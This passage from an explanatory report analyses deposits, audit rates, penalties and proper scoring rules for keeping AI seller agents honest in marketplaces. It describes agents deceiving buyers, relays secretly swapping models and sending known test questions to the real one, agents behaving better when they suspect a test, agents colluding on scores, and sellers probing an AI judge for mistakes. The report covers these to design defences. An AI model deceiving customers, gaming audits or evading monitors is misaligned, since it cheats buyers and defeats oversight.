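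Lei and colleagues' experiment did not test this. Each seller sold between three and four genuine high-quality items per round, and an $18 budget could not have covered both the items and their deposits. Either the deposits did not come out of the budget or most of these items had no warrant.

Van Alstyne would also let people stake followers or reputation points instead of money. That helps an established seller that is short of cash, but a newcomer has no reputation to stake. Staking reputation also fails where ratings are cheap to fake, since a liar can replace what it loses for a few cents. A lender or insurer could put up the deposit for a fee, but it would need its own way to tell honest sellers from dishonest ones.

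Better detection would help more, because it would reduce the deposit that honest sellers have to tie up. The deposit needed to deter a lie is the gain from lying divided by *p*, the probability that a lie leads to a successful challenge. For a seller that gains $5 by passing off a poor item as a good one, the deposit is $20 if only a quarter of lies are successfully challenged, and $5 if all of them are.

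## How often to audit claims and how heavily to penalise false ones

A deposit deters lying only if somebody checks the claim, and buyers seldom challenge a claim that they have no reason to doubt. A platform can arrange the checks itself through truthfulness audits, which do not depend on anyone complaining. An audit has five steps:

1. The auditor chooses a claim, either at random or because something about it looks doubtful.
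2. The auditor obtains evidence, for example by buying the product, testing the service or asking for records.
3. The auditor judges whether the claim is false and whether the seller should have known.
4. The auditor publishes the verdict, which informs buyers and reminds other sellers that audits happen.
5. The platform penalises a seller that made a false claim, by taking a deposit or lowering its reputation score. (Under a scoring rule, the verdict would settle what the seller earns for the probability it stated.)

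### Choosing an audit rate

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification*, studied contracts in which one side knows the facts and the other must pay to check them, and offered the cost of checking as one explanation for simple debt. A lender has no reason to inspect the books of a borrower who repays the agreed sum, because only a borrower who claims to be unable to pay could gain by lying. A marketplace can likewise ignore sellers that advertise their goods as low quality and audit only the claims that raise the price.

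It also doesn't have to audit all of those. In the running example, a seller with only low-quality goods gains $5 by passing one off as high quality. Suppose an audit costs $1 and always reveals the truth, and a seller caught lying loses $20. If the auditor checks a share *a* of claims, the lie changes the seller's expected profit by 5 − 20*a* dollars, which falls to zero when *a* is 25%. Auditing at that rate costs an average of 25 cents per claim. The auditor has to choose claims at random, because checking every fourth listing would leave sellers free to lie in the other three.

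The 25% audit rate works only if sellers believe that the auditor will keep to it. Suppose the auditor keeps the penalties and decides each day whether to check claims. If a share *f* of claims are false, an audit costs $1 and brings in 20*f* dollars on average, so it loses money when fewer than 5% of claims are false. If every seller were honest, this auditor would stop checking, and lying would become profitable again. In the only equilibrium, 5% of claims are false and the auditor checks 25% of all claims. At those rates, neither the auditor nor any seller gains by acting differently.

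In this situation, making audits cheaper reduces lying but not the number of audits. If an audit cost 10 cents, the auditor would keep checking until only 0.5% of claims were false, but would still have to check 25% of all claims to keep sellers from lying more. A larger gain from lying raises the audit rate but leaves the share of false claims unchanged.

To get rid of the last 5%, the platform has to pay for audits it expects to find nothing, which a manager looking for savings will be tempted to cut. Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, analysed this problem for income tax. A government that cannot commit to an audit policy can do as well as one that can if it delegates the policy to a manager whose pay depends on publicly observable totals. A marketplace could similarly pay an outside firm a fixed fee for each randomly chosen audit and keep the penalties itself, so that the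 firm has no reason to stop when it finds few lies.

### Why the penalty cannot simply be enormous

A $2,000 penalty would in theory deter the same lie with one audit in 400 claims. But a platform can take only those of the seller's assets it can reach, a limit economists call limited liability. A seller that can abandon its account risks only its deposit and any future profit it would lose by doing so.

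| Most the platform can take | Audit rate that deters a $5 gain | Audit cost per claim | Share of false claims if the auditor cannot commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 5% | $0.05 | 1% |
| $20 | 25% | $0.25 | 5% |
| $8 | 62.5% | $0.63 | 12.5% |
| $5 | 100% | $1.00 | 20% |
| $4 | No rate is high enough | – | 100% |

When the penalty is too small, the platform can also reward sellers whom an audit finds truthful. With $8 at stake and a $12 reward, an audit leaves a liar $20 worse off than an honest seller, so a 25% audit rate is again enough. The rewards cost an average of $3 per honest claim. The platform could recover that through a higher commission, since honest sellers would get the money back on average.

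Heavy penalties also increase the harm from each of an auditor's mistakes. If the auditor wrongly condemns 1% of the honest sellers it checks, an honest seller loses an average of 5 cents per claim, whether the platform audits 25% of claims with a $20 penalty or 5% with a $100 penalty. But the $100 penalty concentrates the same total loss on fewer sellers, and may put a small seller out of business.

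Sellers usually differ in how much they gain from lying. A seller that could have supplied high-quality goods gains only $2 from a lie, so a 10% audit rate is enough. For 100 claims of each kind, an auditor who can tell the sellers apart needs 35 audits, compared with 50 at a flat rate of 25%. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) presents a general model of such choices, in which the auditor first commits to a policy and the people under audit then respond to it. In earlier models of this type, the auditor chose only where to send inspectors, but here the auditor also chooses how severe the punishment will be. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) adds several auditors, each of whom can check only some of the targets. Marketplace auditors have similar limits, since a program can test a data feed but not a promise about privacy.

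The theory still assumes simpler conditions than any real market has. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives efficient audit policies but leaves open what to do when checks are unreliable or incomplete, or when penalties take more complicated forms.

### Separating lies from honest mistakes

A seller agent may make a false claim by repeating a supplier's error. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes penalising only "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. This standard does not depend on whether the system believed its statement, because beliefs are hard to read in an AI system and a developer could train a system to believe whatever is convenient.

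The auditor first judges how likely the claim is to be false, using everything now known. It then judges whether AI systems of the time could have recognised that the claim was likely to be false, using the information that the agent had or that its owner should have given it. An owner therefore cannot escape a penalty by hiding bad test results from its agent or by using a weak model.

One way to apply that standard is to compare a claim with what other agents would have said. Evans and colleagues imagine an agent that claims its hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type. The claim is negligent if nearly all other sales agents would describe the same hats more accurately. As they acknowledge, this test fails when every agent has the same reason to exaggerate. The merchants in Yang and colleagues' simulation invented most of what they added, so a false listing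 would have looked normal beside its rivals. Evans and colleagues' alternative is to train separate AI systems to rate how accurate statements are. A claim would count as negligent if both the auditors and these systems rated it below a set threshold.

They also want sanctions to rise sharply with severity. One formula they suggest gives each statement an accuracy score, from 0 for an obvious falsehood to 1 for a clear truth, and measures severity as

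(1 − accuracy)<sup>*k*</sup>

where a higher *k* gives more weight to the worst falsehoods. With *k* = 3, a half-truth with an accuracy of 0.5 has a severity of 0.125, so eight half-truths count as much as one outright lie.

A profit-seeking agent could exploit this leniency. Suppose a half-truth gains the seller $2.50, half as much as the outright lie, and the penalty, $20 times the severity, is also $2.50. At a 25% audit rate, the seller pays an average penalty of only 63 cents, so the half-truth is profitable. To deter exaggerations of every size at one audit rate, the penalty for each has to be at least proportional to the gain from it.

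Judging negligence can take much longer than a $1 check allows. Evans and colleagues suggest starting with cheap software and passing only the uncertain cases to more thorough investigators. If a 2-cent program screened every claim and referred one in 50 to a $20 expert, the average cost per claim would be 42 cents.

### Has the seller swapped the model?

Agents also buy access to language models. Because buyers see only the text that comes back, a seller can easily cheat by running a cheaper model than the one it advertises, or by overstating the number of tokens (the words and word fragments it charges for).

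The first fraud can be very profitable. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists the prices of 16 models in September 2026. A million output tokens cost $10 from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and 15 cents from gpt-oss-120b, a smaller OpenAI model that anyone can download, and input prices differed by the same ratio. A relay, a reseller that passes requests on to models, could charge for GPT-6 Sol, run gpt-oss-120b and save up to 98.5% of the cost.

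*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined the tests available at the time and how a dishonest seller could defeat each one.

| Test | What the auditor does | How a seller can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Identity question | Asks the model what it is | Add a hidden instruction to give another name |
| Text classifier | Trains a program to recognise each model's style | Run a compressed copy of the advertised model |
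| Benchmark | Compares scores on standard exam questions | Recognise the questions and send them to the real model |
| Equality test | Compares many responses with those of a trusted copy | Swap the model for only some requests |
| Token probabilities | Compares the probabilities behind each word with those of a trusted copy | Refuse to disclose them |

A compressed, or quantised, copy of a model stores the model's numbers less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run. Classifiers used to tell such copies from the originals were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The equality test also did no better than chance when the seller used a substitute model for 20% of requests.

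These evasions also limit what the seller gains. Swapping the model on a fifth of requests saves only a fifth as much as swapping it on all of them, and a compressed copy is hard to detect partly because it performs nearly as well as the original. On one exam, the compressed Llama 3 70B scored 77.8% and the original 78.2%. Cai and colleagues still conclude that no software test works reliably against a determined seller, and they see more promise in hardware that can prove which model ran.

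*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers do not sell it. Researchers had used 17 such services in 187 academic papers. The team tested eight models at each of three services by sending set questions and matching the answers to a database of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. Two services that sold GPT-5, for example, appeared to be running a small open model called GLM-4-9B.

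In a trial with known models, this matching test wrongly flagged honest sellers 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain 11 mismatches. But four of the 11 do not look like fraud, because the test matched them to a larger or newer model than the advertised one, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and a seller would have little financial reason to make that swap. Those cases may reflect careless routing or errors in the test.

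A seller can also pass the identity test and still deliver poor work. All three services passed for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model's accuracy on a medical exam was about 37% through them and 84% through Google. An auditor who checked only the model's identity would have missed this gap in accuracy, which mattered most to the buyer.

### What a five-cent audit changes

Miao and colleagues' newer test is simple and cheap. It relies on models giving some answers more often than others when asked to pick a number, letter or colour. The auditor asks the official service five such questions 1,000 times each, then asks the relay the same questions 50 times each and compares how often each answer comes up. Suppose the official model answers 7 in 600 of 1,000 replies and the relay answers 7 in 10 of 50. If both ran the same model, a gap that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a million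 audits.

The test combines the five comparisons so that one revealing question can outweigh four uninformative ones. For the four models whose costs Miao and colleagues examined, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time when the relay either ran the advertised model or replaced it completely. One audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, plus at most 96 cents for the official record, which the auditor can reuse.

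At such prices, a platform can audit often enough that a seller gains little from lying before it is caught. Suppose a customer spends $100 a month on GPT-6 Sol through a relay that secretly runs gpt-oss-120b. With one audit a month, the relay could save $98.50 before anyone caught it, so the platform would need a deposit of about that much. Daily audits would cost $1.05 a month and reduce both the saving and the deposit needed to about $3.28. But someone has to be able to collect the deposit. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that individuals without a transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 shadow services, and that four services had already closed.

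The test also has gaps. None of the 16 models was a compressed copy of another, so the results do not show whether the test can detect that kind of substitution, which Cai and colleagues' classifiers failed to do. A relay that recognised the five questions could pass by sending them to the real model. Miao and colleagues can estimate what share of requests a relay diverts, but they have tried this only in simulations of relays that divert requests at a constant rate. For some models, a small change to the settings triggered a flag even though the model was the right one. A failed test therefore shows that the service differs from the official one, but the auditor needs more evidence before calling it fraud.

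### Has the seller overstated the tokens?

Token counts are harder for a buyer to question because the same text can correspond to several counts. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the word "Damascus". A model might produce it as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", but the seller could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The buyer would then pay twice as much for the same word.

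Making sellers disclose the probability of each token would help, because many false splits would look implausible. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest plausible split is computationally hard in general, but a cheating seller doesn't need the longest one. With their simple method, a seller could overcharge users of a small Llama model by up to 11.2% while reporting only plausible tokens. That figure comes from settings that let the model choose very unlikely words, and the overcharge fell to 1.8% or 0.28% under tighter settings.

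Charging by the character instead of by the token would remove the incentive, because a seller would earn nothing extra by splitting a word differently. The seller's profit would vary from one response to the next, since its costs would still depend on tokens, but the seller could set a price that kept its average margin the same. Charging by the character doesn't help with hidden reasoning, the text some models produce before they answer, because a buyer cannot count characters it never sees.

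Where sellers still charge by the token, an auditor can test the bills. In the method that Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, developed, the auditor uses the model to estimate how many tokens it would normally need for each response. The difference between the reported number and this estimate is *E*. The auditor keeps a running score *M*, which starts at 1, and after each response multiplies it by

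1 + *λE*

where *λ* is a small constant that sets how strongly the score reacts. For an honest seller, *E* averages zero and the score has no tendency to rise. The chance that it ever passes 20 is at most 5%, so the auditor accuses the seller when it does. With the *λ* of 0.07 that they used for one model, a steady overstatement of one token per response would take the score past 20 after 45 responses, and three tokens would do so after 16. Real responses vary more, but in the experiments the test caught cheating sellers within about 70 responses. It did not accuse any honest seller in 450 audits of up to 100 responses each.

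The auditor can also run this test on old bills, so a seller cannot escape by becoming honest when the audit begins. The main obstacle is that the auditor needs access to the model's probabilities, which the owner of a private model may refuse. The experiments used only simulated sellers and tested only two methods of cheating.

### Unannounced test jobs

Many frauds leave no bill to re-examine, so an auditor has to detect the fraud as it happens. The auditor can mix test jobs with real ones, much as shops use mystery shoppers. *SwarmScore V2 Canary* (Stone, 2026) proposes such a scheme for AI agents. It is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, but it is not itself a standard. The IETF says on its page that people should cite such drafts only as "work in progress".

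Stone's tests measure whether an agent refuses harmful requests, but much of their design would carry over to audits of sales claims. The platform pays for the test sessions and keeps them separate from customers' work. Each test follows three to five turns of realistic conversation, which makes it harder to recognise. The platform would retire the most-used tests every month and add new ones, so that agents cannot memorise them. Operators learn in advance that testing will take place.

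Testing becomes compulsory once an operator's agents together reach 25 transactions or 50 sessions in 90 days, or handle a single transaction of at least $5,000. Counting by operator prevents a firm from avoiding tests by spreading its work over many agents. An operator can still avoid testing by stopping at 24 small transactions, and Stone suggests keeping a record of those who repeatedly come close to the limit.

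The draft's scoring needs work. It weights each test according to the harm at stake, and an agent's score is the weighted percentage of tests it passes. In the worked example, an agent earns 9 points out of a possible 12 and scores 75, but the draft's own formula gives a maximum of 10.1, which makes the score 89. The draft also assumes that agents with better scores cause fewer real incidents, which Stone lists as still needing to be checked.

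To audit sales claims in this way, a platform could order a data feed through an ordinary-looking account and compare it with the listing. Stone's scheme requires at least ten tests for a score, but an agent that cheats on one job in ten has a 35% chance of completing ten test orders without cheating. Catching such an agent with 95% probability takes 29 tests, even if every test looks like a real job.

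## Why auditors err and how audited agents adapt

The audit rates above assume an auditor who reports what it finds, but an auditor who depends on the seller for work may not. The best evidence on how to change this comes from Indian factories. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a new audit system over two years with Gujarat's pollution regulator.

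### Who pays the auditor

From 1996, many highly polluting plants in Gujarat had to submit a yearly audit, based on three visits to measure pollutants in their water and air. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could withdraw a firm's licence for filing false reports, but it rarely checked reports closely. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about $800, but plants paid about $480 on average, so many auditors probably reported readings they had not taken.

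The experiment covered 473 plants and changed the rules for a randomly chosen half of them.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Who pays, and how much | The plant, about $480 | A central fund, $900 |
| Who checks the auditor | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeat 20% of readings unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay from $700 to $1,050 depending on accuracy |
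| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, and most of their readings fell just below it. In independent checks at the same plants, 59% of readings were above the limit.

Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules, so the reform did not work simply by attracting better auditors. Some false reporting remained. For airborne particles, 39% of the reformed audits still gave a reading just below the limit, compared with 14% of the independent checks.

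Plants also polluted less once the regulator had more accurate reports, with average pollution falling by 0.21 standard deviations. That estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrinks to 0.11 when their readings are capped at the 99th percentile. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose.

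Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot tell how much each one contributed. The bonuses probably helped, because reported pollution jumped when they began, but all the reformed audits got them at the same time. The changes probably depend on each other. An auditor could take higher pay and still invent the readings if nobody repeated them. Repeating the readings would help less if plants could still choose the auditor with the most lenient reputation.

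The same problem arises when a seller agent's principal hires the firm that certifies its claims. In the running example, a seller caught lying loses $20, so a false pass could save the seller $20 once an auditor has picked its claim. If someone rechecks a fifth of all verdicts, the false pass survives four times in five, and the seller would pay a bribe of at most $16 for it. That bribe is unattractive if the auditor loses at least $80 when a recheck exposes the false pass. An auditor that makes 10 cents of profit on each $1 audit would need 800 audits to earn that much.

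Raising the seller's penalty to $100 multiplies by five both the largest bribe the seller would pay and the loss needed to deter the auditor from taking it. A platform that saves money by auditing rarely and punishing heavily therefore has to supervise its auditors more closely.

### Shopping for a lenient verdict

Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, often take their fees from the borrowers they rate. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. In 2008, New York's attorney general got rating agencies to agree to upfront payment. That stops a borrower from withholding the fee after a bad rating, but the borrower can still go to another agency for its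 next rating.

Limits on how long an auditor may serve one client have a similar weakness. Gujarat already had a three-year limit when auditors falsely reported nearly a third of readings as compliant. The limit didn't prevent this because a lenient auditor could still expect work from other plants.

Shopping around for auditors can help a dishonest seller even when every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor independently passes 10% of false claims by mistake. A seller that hires five of them to check a false claim and publishes only the best verdict has a 41% chance of getting a pass. At $1 an audit, this isn't worth doing to sell one $8 item, but it is for a listing that will bring in hundreds of buyers. A platform can prevent it by assigning the auditor at random, or by making sellers register each audit before it starts so that buyers can see the failures.

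### The platform's stake in the verdict

A platform that assigns the auditors may have a financial reason to be lenient with sellers. With a 10% commission, it earns 80 cents when a low-quality item sells as high-quality for $8, but only 30 cents when the same item is described honestly and sells for $3.

The platform may lose the customer, though. If that customer would otherwise have bought an $8 item every round, the lost commissions are worth $7.20 today at a discount factor of 0.9. The platform profits from tolerating the lie if fewer than about 7% of cheated buyers leave. Almost no buyers leave over lies about credence qualities, so the platform has the least reason to audit those claims, even though they need it most.

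Competition from stricter platforms could change this if buyers can tell which platforms are strict, but a platform's own figures don't help them much. Trustpilot, a review site, estimates that more than one in ten of the reviews it received last year were fake, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026). A high number of removals could mean that a site detects fakes well or that it receives many of them, and the count excludes any fakes it missed.

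### What the law requires

A US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule against fake reviews has been in full effect since October 2024. Under the rule, whose text appears in the FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025), a business may not write or sell fake reviews, buy reviews that it should know are fake, or pay for reviews on condition that they are positive. Courts can impose penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

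The rule is much less strict for platforms, and much of it does not apply to a marketplace for other firms' goods. Its bans on buying and procuring fake reviews exempt a business "merely engaging in consumer review hosting". Its ban on hiding bad reviews while implying that the rest are the full set covers only reviews of products that the business itself sells. The rule also defines a review as an evaluation by a consumer or supposed consumer, so it is unclear whether a rating from a company's buyer agent counts.

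Enforcement has been slow. When the FTC sent ten warning letters in December 2025, it had alleged a violation of the rule in only one case, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Two more cases followed in spring 2026. Nelson Mullins' *Seeing Stars* describes a proposed settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement marketed as making children taller, over allegations that they rewarded customers for five-star reviews and had employees post fake ones. In the second case, a lawsuit, the FTC alleges that Premium Home Service, a Chicago-area company, created thousands of listings for repair firms that did not exist and posted five-star reviews to dilute real customers' one-star ratings.

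All three cases are against sellers. In theory, a $53,088 penalty would cancel a $2 gain even if courts punished only one fake in 26,000. But a penalty is no use against a seller that has disappeared, and with so few cases, a seller might reasonably expect never to be penalized.

UK law puts more of the burden on platforms. Since April 2025, anyone who publishes reviews has had to take "reasonable and proportionate steps" to keep out fakes, and Travers Smith's *Preventing fake reviews* explains that this duty covers online marketplaces. A platform can hire another firm to monitor reviews, but the government's *Short guide for businesses publishing consumer reviews* says the platform remains responsible. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court.

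The CMA opened five investigations in March 2026, according to its *Fake and misleading reviews*. One concerns whether the food delivery platform Just Eat inflated some restaurants' and grocers' star ratings. Two others concern one-star reviews that may never have appeared on the car sales site Autotrader, where an outside company, Feefo, moderated them. The suspicions in these three cases are about those who run and check the ratings, and a rule aimed only at sellers would not cover them. The CMA had reached no conclusions when it opened the cases, and all five were still under way in October, according to Cochrane (2026), in *Direct consumer enforcement*.

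European Union law similarly bans a trader from presenting reviews as the work of real customers unless it has taken reasonable steps to check that they are. The trader must also tell shoppers whether and how it checks.

A company can hide bad reviews without sophisticated technology. In August 2026, a New Zealand court ordered the company behind The TV Shop to pay NZ$1.1 million, partly because staff had posted reviews without disclosing that they worked there. The company also withheld reviews of three stars or fewer unless the customer answered a follow-up email, according to News Wire's *Countdown timers and filtered reviews are now a legal risk* (2026). Sending such an email only to unhappy customers biases the score, even though an honest platform might use one to confirm a purchase.

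Regulators have been less consistent about suppliers of fake reviews. Singapore's consumer watchdog has accused one provider of selling fake review services, including AI-written reviews, to about 100 businesses, according to AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026). But the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing tool whose subscribers could generate reviews. Mondaq reports that the agency found the original complaint legally inadequate and the order an undue burden on AI innovation.

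In Britain, businesses are responsible if an AI agent they use does something illegal, according to the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. Any penalty for an agent's false claim therefore falls on the seller, but someone still has to discover that the claim is false.

### When the auditor is a language model

Because agents can post claims far faster than people can check them, platforms are likely to use language models for much of the checking. A model earns no fee, but the firm that runs it does and has a reason to protect it. Models also make mistakes, and even a low error rate matters when most claims are true.

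Suppose an AI judge catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. If 50 claims in 1,000 are false, it flags 45 false claims and about 48 true ones, so more than half of its flags are wrong. Sending every flagged claim to a $20 human expert would cost about $1.85 per claim screened. The screening program in the previous section cost only 42 cents per claim in total, because it referred just one claim in 50.

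The experts would clear the honest sellers but never see the five lies the judge missed, so they also need to check a random sample of the claims it passed. If they examine 300 and find no lies, the platform can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of passed claims are false.

Human checks can also show how common lying is, even when many of the judge's individual verdicts are wrong. If the judge catches a share *s* of lies and wrongly flags a share *w* of true claims, then

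share of false claims = (share flagged − *w*)/(*s* − *w*)

In the example, the judge flags 9.25% of claims, and (0.0925 − 0.05)/(0.9 − 0.05) gives the correct 5%. A platform could use this estimate to set its audit rate, but not to decide whether a particular seller lied.

In El and Zou's headline result, only one of three GPT-4o checks found any increase in misrepresentation, which shows how much can depend on a single run of an AI judge. Using several judges reduces random errors. If three judges each get 10% of claims wrong independently, a majority vote is wrong on only 2.8%. But judges built on similar models, or trained on similar text, may fail on the same claims. If all three are wrong together on 5% of claims, and the rest of their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 5.8%. Adding more judges that share those errors would not bring the rate below 5%. A seller agent built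 on the same model as the judge may also share its factual errors, so that both accept the same mistaken product detail.

The bigger danger is that sellers can look for the auditor's mistakes. El and Zou trained their models on the choices of simulated customers, and a seller could train on an auditor's verdicts in the same way, though it might not need to. If an auditor approves a tenth of false claims and the seller can test 22 versions of a listing on it, there is a 90% chance that it approves at least one. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, which overstates the seller's chances because versions of the same lie will often fail for the same reason. But attempts cost almost nothing, so the seller can make many more.

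A platform can limit a seller's attempts, keep its judge's exact configuration private, and keep the seller's prose away from the judge. If the seller claims that a service is available 99.9% of the time, the judge needs only that number and the monitoring log, so fluent writing cannot sway it. But this judge would miss a listing that misleads through emphasis and omission while every number in it is correct. A second judge, or a person, would have to read the listing as a buyer would.

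### How sellers adapt to audits

Sellers also change their conduct to suit the audit. In Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its pollution controls or run its boiler less on the day of the visit. Duflo and colleagues thought this more likely under the reformed system, where a plant could no longer count on a friendly auditor. A relay adapts in a similar way when it sends known benchmark questions to the real model and everything else to a cheap one.

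Other sellers may tell the truth only where an auditor can check. Suppose checking a seller's uptime costs $1, checking how it handles customer data costs $20, and lying about either earns the seller $5. If the penalty for a detected lie is $20, the platform has to check a quarter of each kind of claim to deter lying. That costs an average of 25 cents per uptime claim but $5 per data-handling claim, as much as the seller gains by lying. A platform on a budget will check only uptime. Buyers who see an "audited" badge may then trust both claims, which makes lying about data handling more profitable.

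The platform can set a larger penalty for claims that are expensive to check. If the vendor puts up $100, the platform can check 5% of data-handling claims at an average cost of $1 each. If the vendor cannot put up $100, the badge should at least list the claims the auditor examined.

An agent may also behave better whenever it suspects a test, so a clean test record is weaker evidence about its ordinary work.

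Rotating the tests makes it harder for sellers to prepare for an audit. Suppose a seller has learned 80 of an auditor's 100 tests, and each audit uses five at random. The seller will recognise all five in 32% of audits. If the auditor replaces 40 of the known tests, the share falls below 1%. But new tests cost money to write and check, and scores from different months become harder to compare. An honest seller also has less chance to find and fix its faults before an audit.

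Real jobs are better tests because an agent's conduct on them is what matters. A 95% chance of catching an agent that cheats on one job in ten requires 29 tests (see the previous section). Buying 29 items at $8 each would cost $232 before any inspection. The platform could instead pay 29 randomly chosen customers $1 each to let an auditor examine what they received. Some will refuse, especially if the work contains confidential data, and a seller that can guess who will refuse may treat those customers worse.

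Auditing past transactions avoids some of these problems, since a seller cannot go back and do the work honestly. The auditor needs records that the seller could not have altered, and the platform needs to keep the deposit until the audit is over. At 10% annual interest, holding a $20 deposit for 30 days costs an honest seller about 16 cents, but holding it for a year costs $2, half the profit on a high-quality sale.

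## Scoring rules that reward calibrated claims

Audits and deposits suit flat promises, but an honest seller often doesn't know whether its promise will come true. A coding agent, for example, can't be sure its program will pass the buyer's tests. Instead of promising a pass, it could say "90% likely to pass your tests", and the platform could pay it according to how that number compares with the result. One failure would not prove the agent lied, since a job with a 90% chance of passing fails one time in ten. But under the right payment rule, the agent would still expect to earn less if it exaggerated.

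### Why stating the true belief earns most

A scoring rule sets a payment or penalty for every combination of stated probability and outcome. It is strictly proper if an agent can maximize its expected payment only by stating the probability it believes. The best-known example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. The penalty is (*q* − *o*)², where *q* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

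An agent that believes the chance of success is *p* but states *q* expects a penalty of

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Both sides expand to *p* − 2*pq* + *q*². The agent's statement cannot change *p*(1 − *p*), and (*q* − *p*)² is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Any other *q* raises the expected penalty, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

An agent that believes a claim is 70% likely to be true therefore expects a penalty of 0.21 if it reports 70% and 0.25 if it reports 90%. Simpler payment rules give it no such reason to be honest. The table shows what the same agent would expect to earn under four of these simpler rules.

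| The platform pays | Agent says 70% | Agent says 90% | Agent says 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 for success | $0.70 | $0.70 | $0.70 |
| $1 if the result is on the side of 50% that the agent chose | $0.70 | $0.70 | $0.70 |
| The probability, in dollars, that the agent gave to what happened | $0.58 | $0.66 | $0.70 |
| $1 minus the Brier penalty | $0.79 | $0.75 | $0.70 |

If the platform pays only for success, or for an estimate on the right side of 50%, exaggerating doesn't reduce the agent's pay, so it can claim whatever attracts customers. Paying the agent in proportion to the probability it gave the actual outcome is worse, though it looks fairer, because an agent that believes success is more than 50% likely expects to earn the most by claiming 100%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) uses this as an example of a natural but poor rule.

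The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It pays the natural logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the actual outcome, so the agent that believes 70% expects −0.61 if it says 70% and −0.76 if it says 90%. The Brier penalty cannot exceed 1, but the log score is minus infinity for an agent that says 100% and fails. No deposit could cover that loss, so a marketplace using the log score would have to ban stated probabilities very close to 0% or 100%.

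The choice of scoring rule can also determine which seller scores better, because proper rules often rank the same forecasters differently, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out. Suppose two agents each complete 99 of 100 jobs, and one always gives a 99.9% chance of success while the other always gives 97%. The first has the better Brier score, with an average penalty of 0.0100 against 0.0103. The second has the better log score, −0.065 against −0.070, because the log score penalizes the first agent's one failure much more heavily.

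The statistician Leonard Savage found a way to draw every proper rule as a curve. The curve shows the score an honest agent expects at each belief, from 0% on the left to 100% on the right. For a strictly proper rule, the curve is strictly convex, which means that it bends upwards everywhere. A line that touches the curve at the probability the agent states gives the agent's score for success at the right edge and its score for failure at the left edge. If the agent misstates its belief, its expected score is the height of this line at its true belief. The line is below the curve there, so the agent expects a lower score than if it had been honest. With the Brier score, the line for a 90% claim runs from −0.81 on the left to −0.01 on the right. An agent that claims 90% but believes 70% expects a score of −0.25, while an honest claim of 70% would give it an expected score of −0.21. Any other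 strictly convex curve gives another strictly proper rule.

### Small exaggerations, cautious sellers and easy jobs

The average cost of a misstatement grows with the square of its size, so small ones cost very little. If the platform charges $8 times the Brier penalty, overstating a belief by 20 points costs 32 cents on average, while overstating it by 5 points costs 2 cents. An agent also has little reason to spend money correcting an honest error of 5 points. The 2-cent cost does even less to deter overstatement if the stated probability also decides who wins the job.

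The proof assumes that the agent cares only about its average earnings. A cautious principal might accept a lower average to avoid a bad result. Its agent can reduce the risk by stating a probability closer to 50%, which makes the payments for success and failure more alike. Suppose the platform pays $1 minus the Brier penalty and the principal's utility is the square root of the payment. If the agent believes the chance of success is 70%, it should report about 65%. The platform can correct this by using the score to set the agent's chance of winning a fixed prize, since even a cautious principal wants the highest chance of winning. A firm with thousands of small jobs has much less reason to be cautious.

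Scoring several agents on the same job lets them collude. Suppose one believes the job has a 60% chance of success and the other 80%, and they agree to both report 70%. This lowers their combined Brier penalty by 0.02 whether the job succeeds (from 0.20 to 0.18) or fails (from 1.00 to 0.98), and it hides their disagreement from the platform. Neyman constructs a joint payment rule that prevents this kind of collusion, but leaves open whether any rule can prevent broader kinds.

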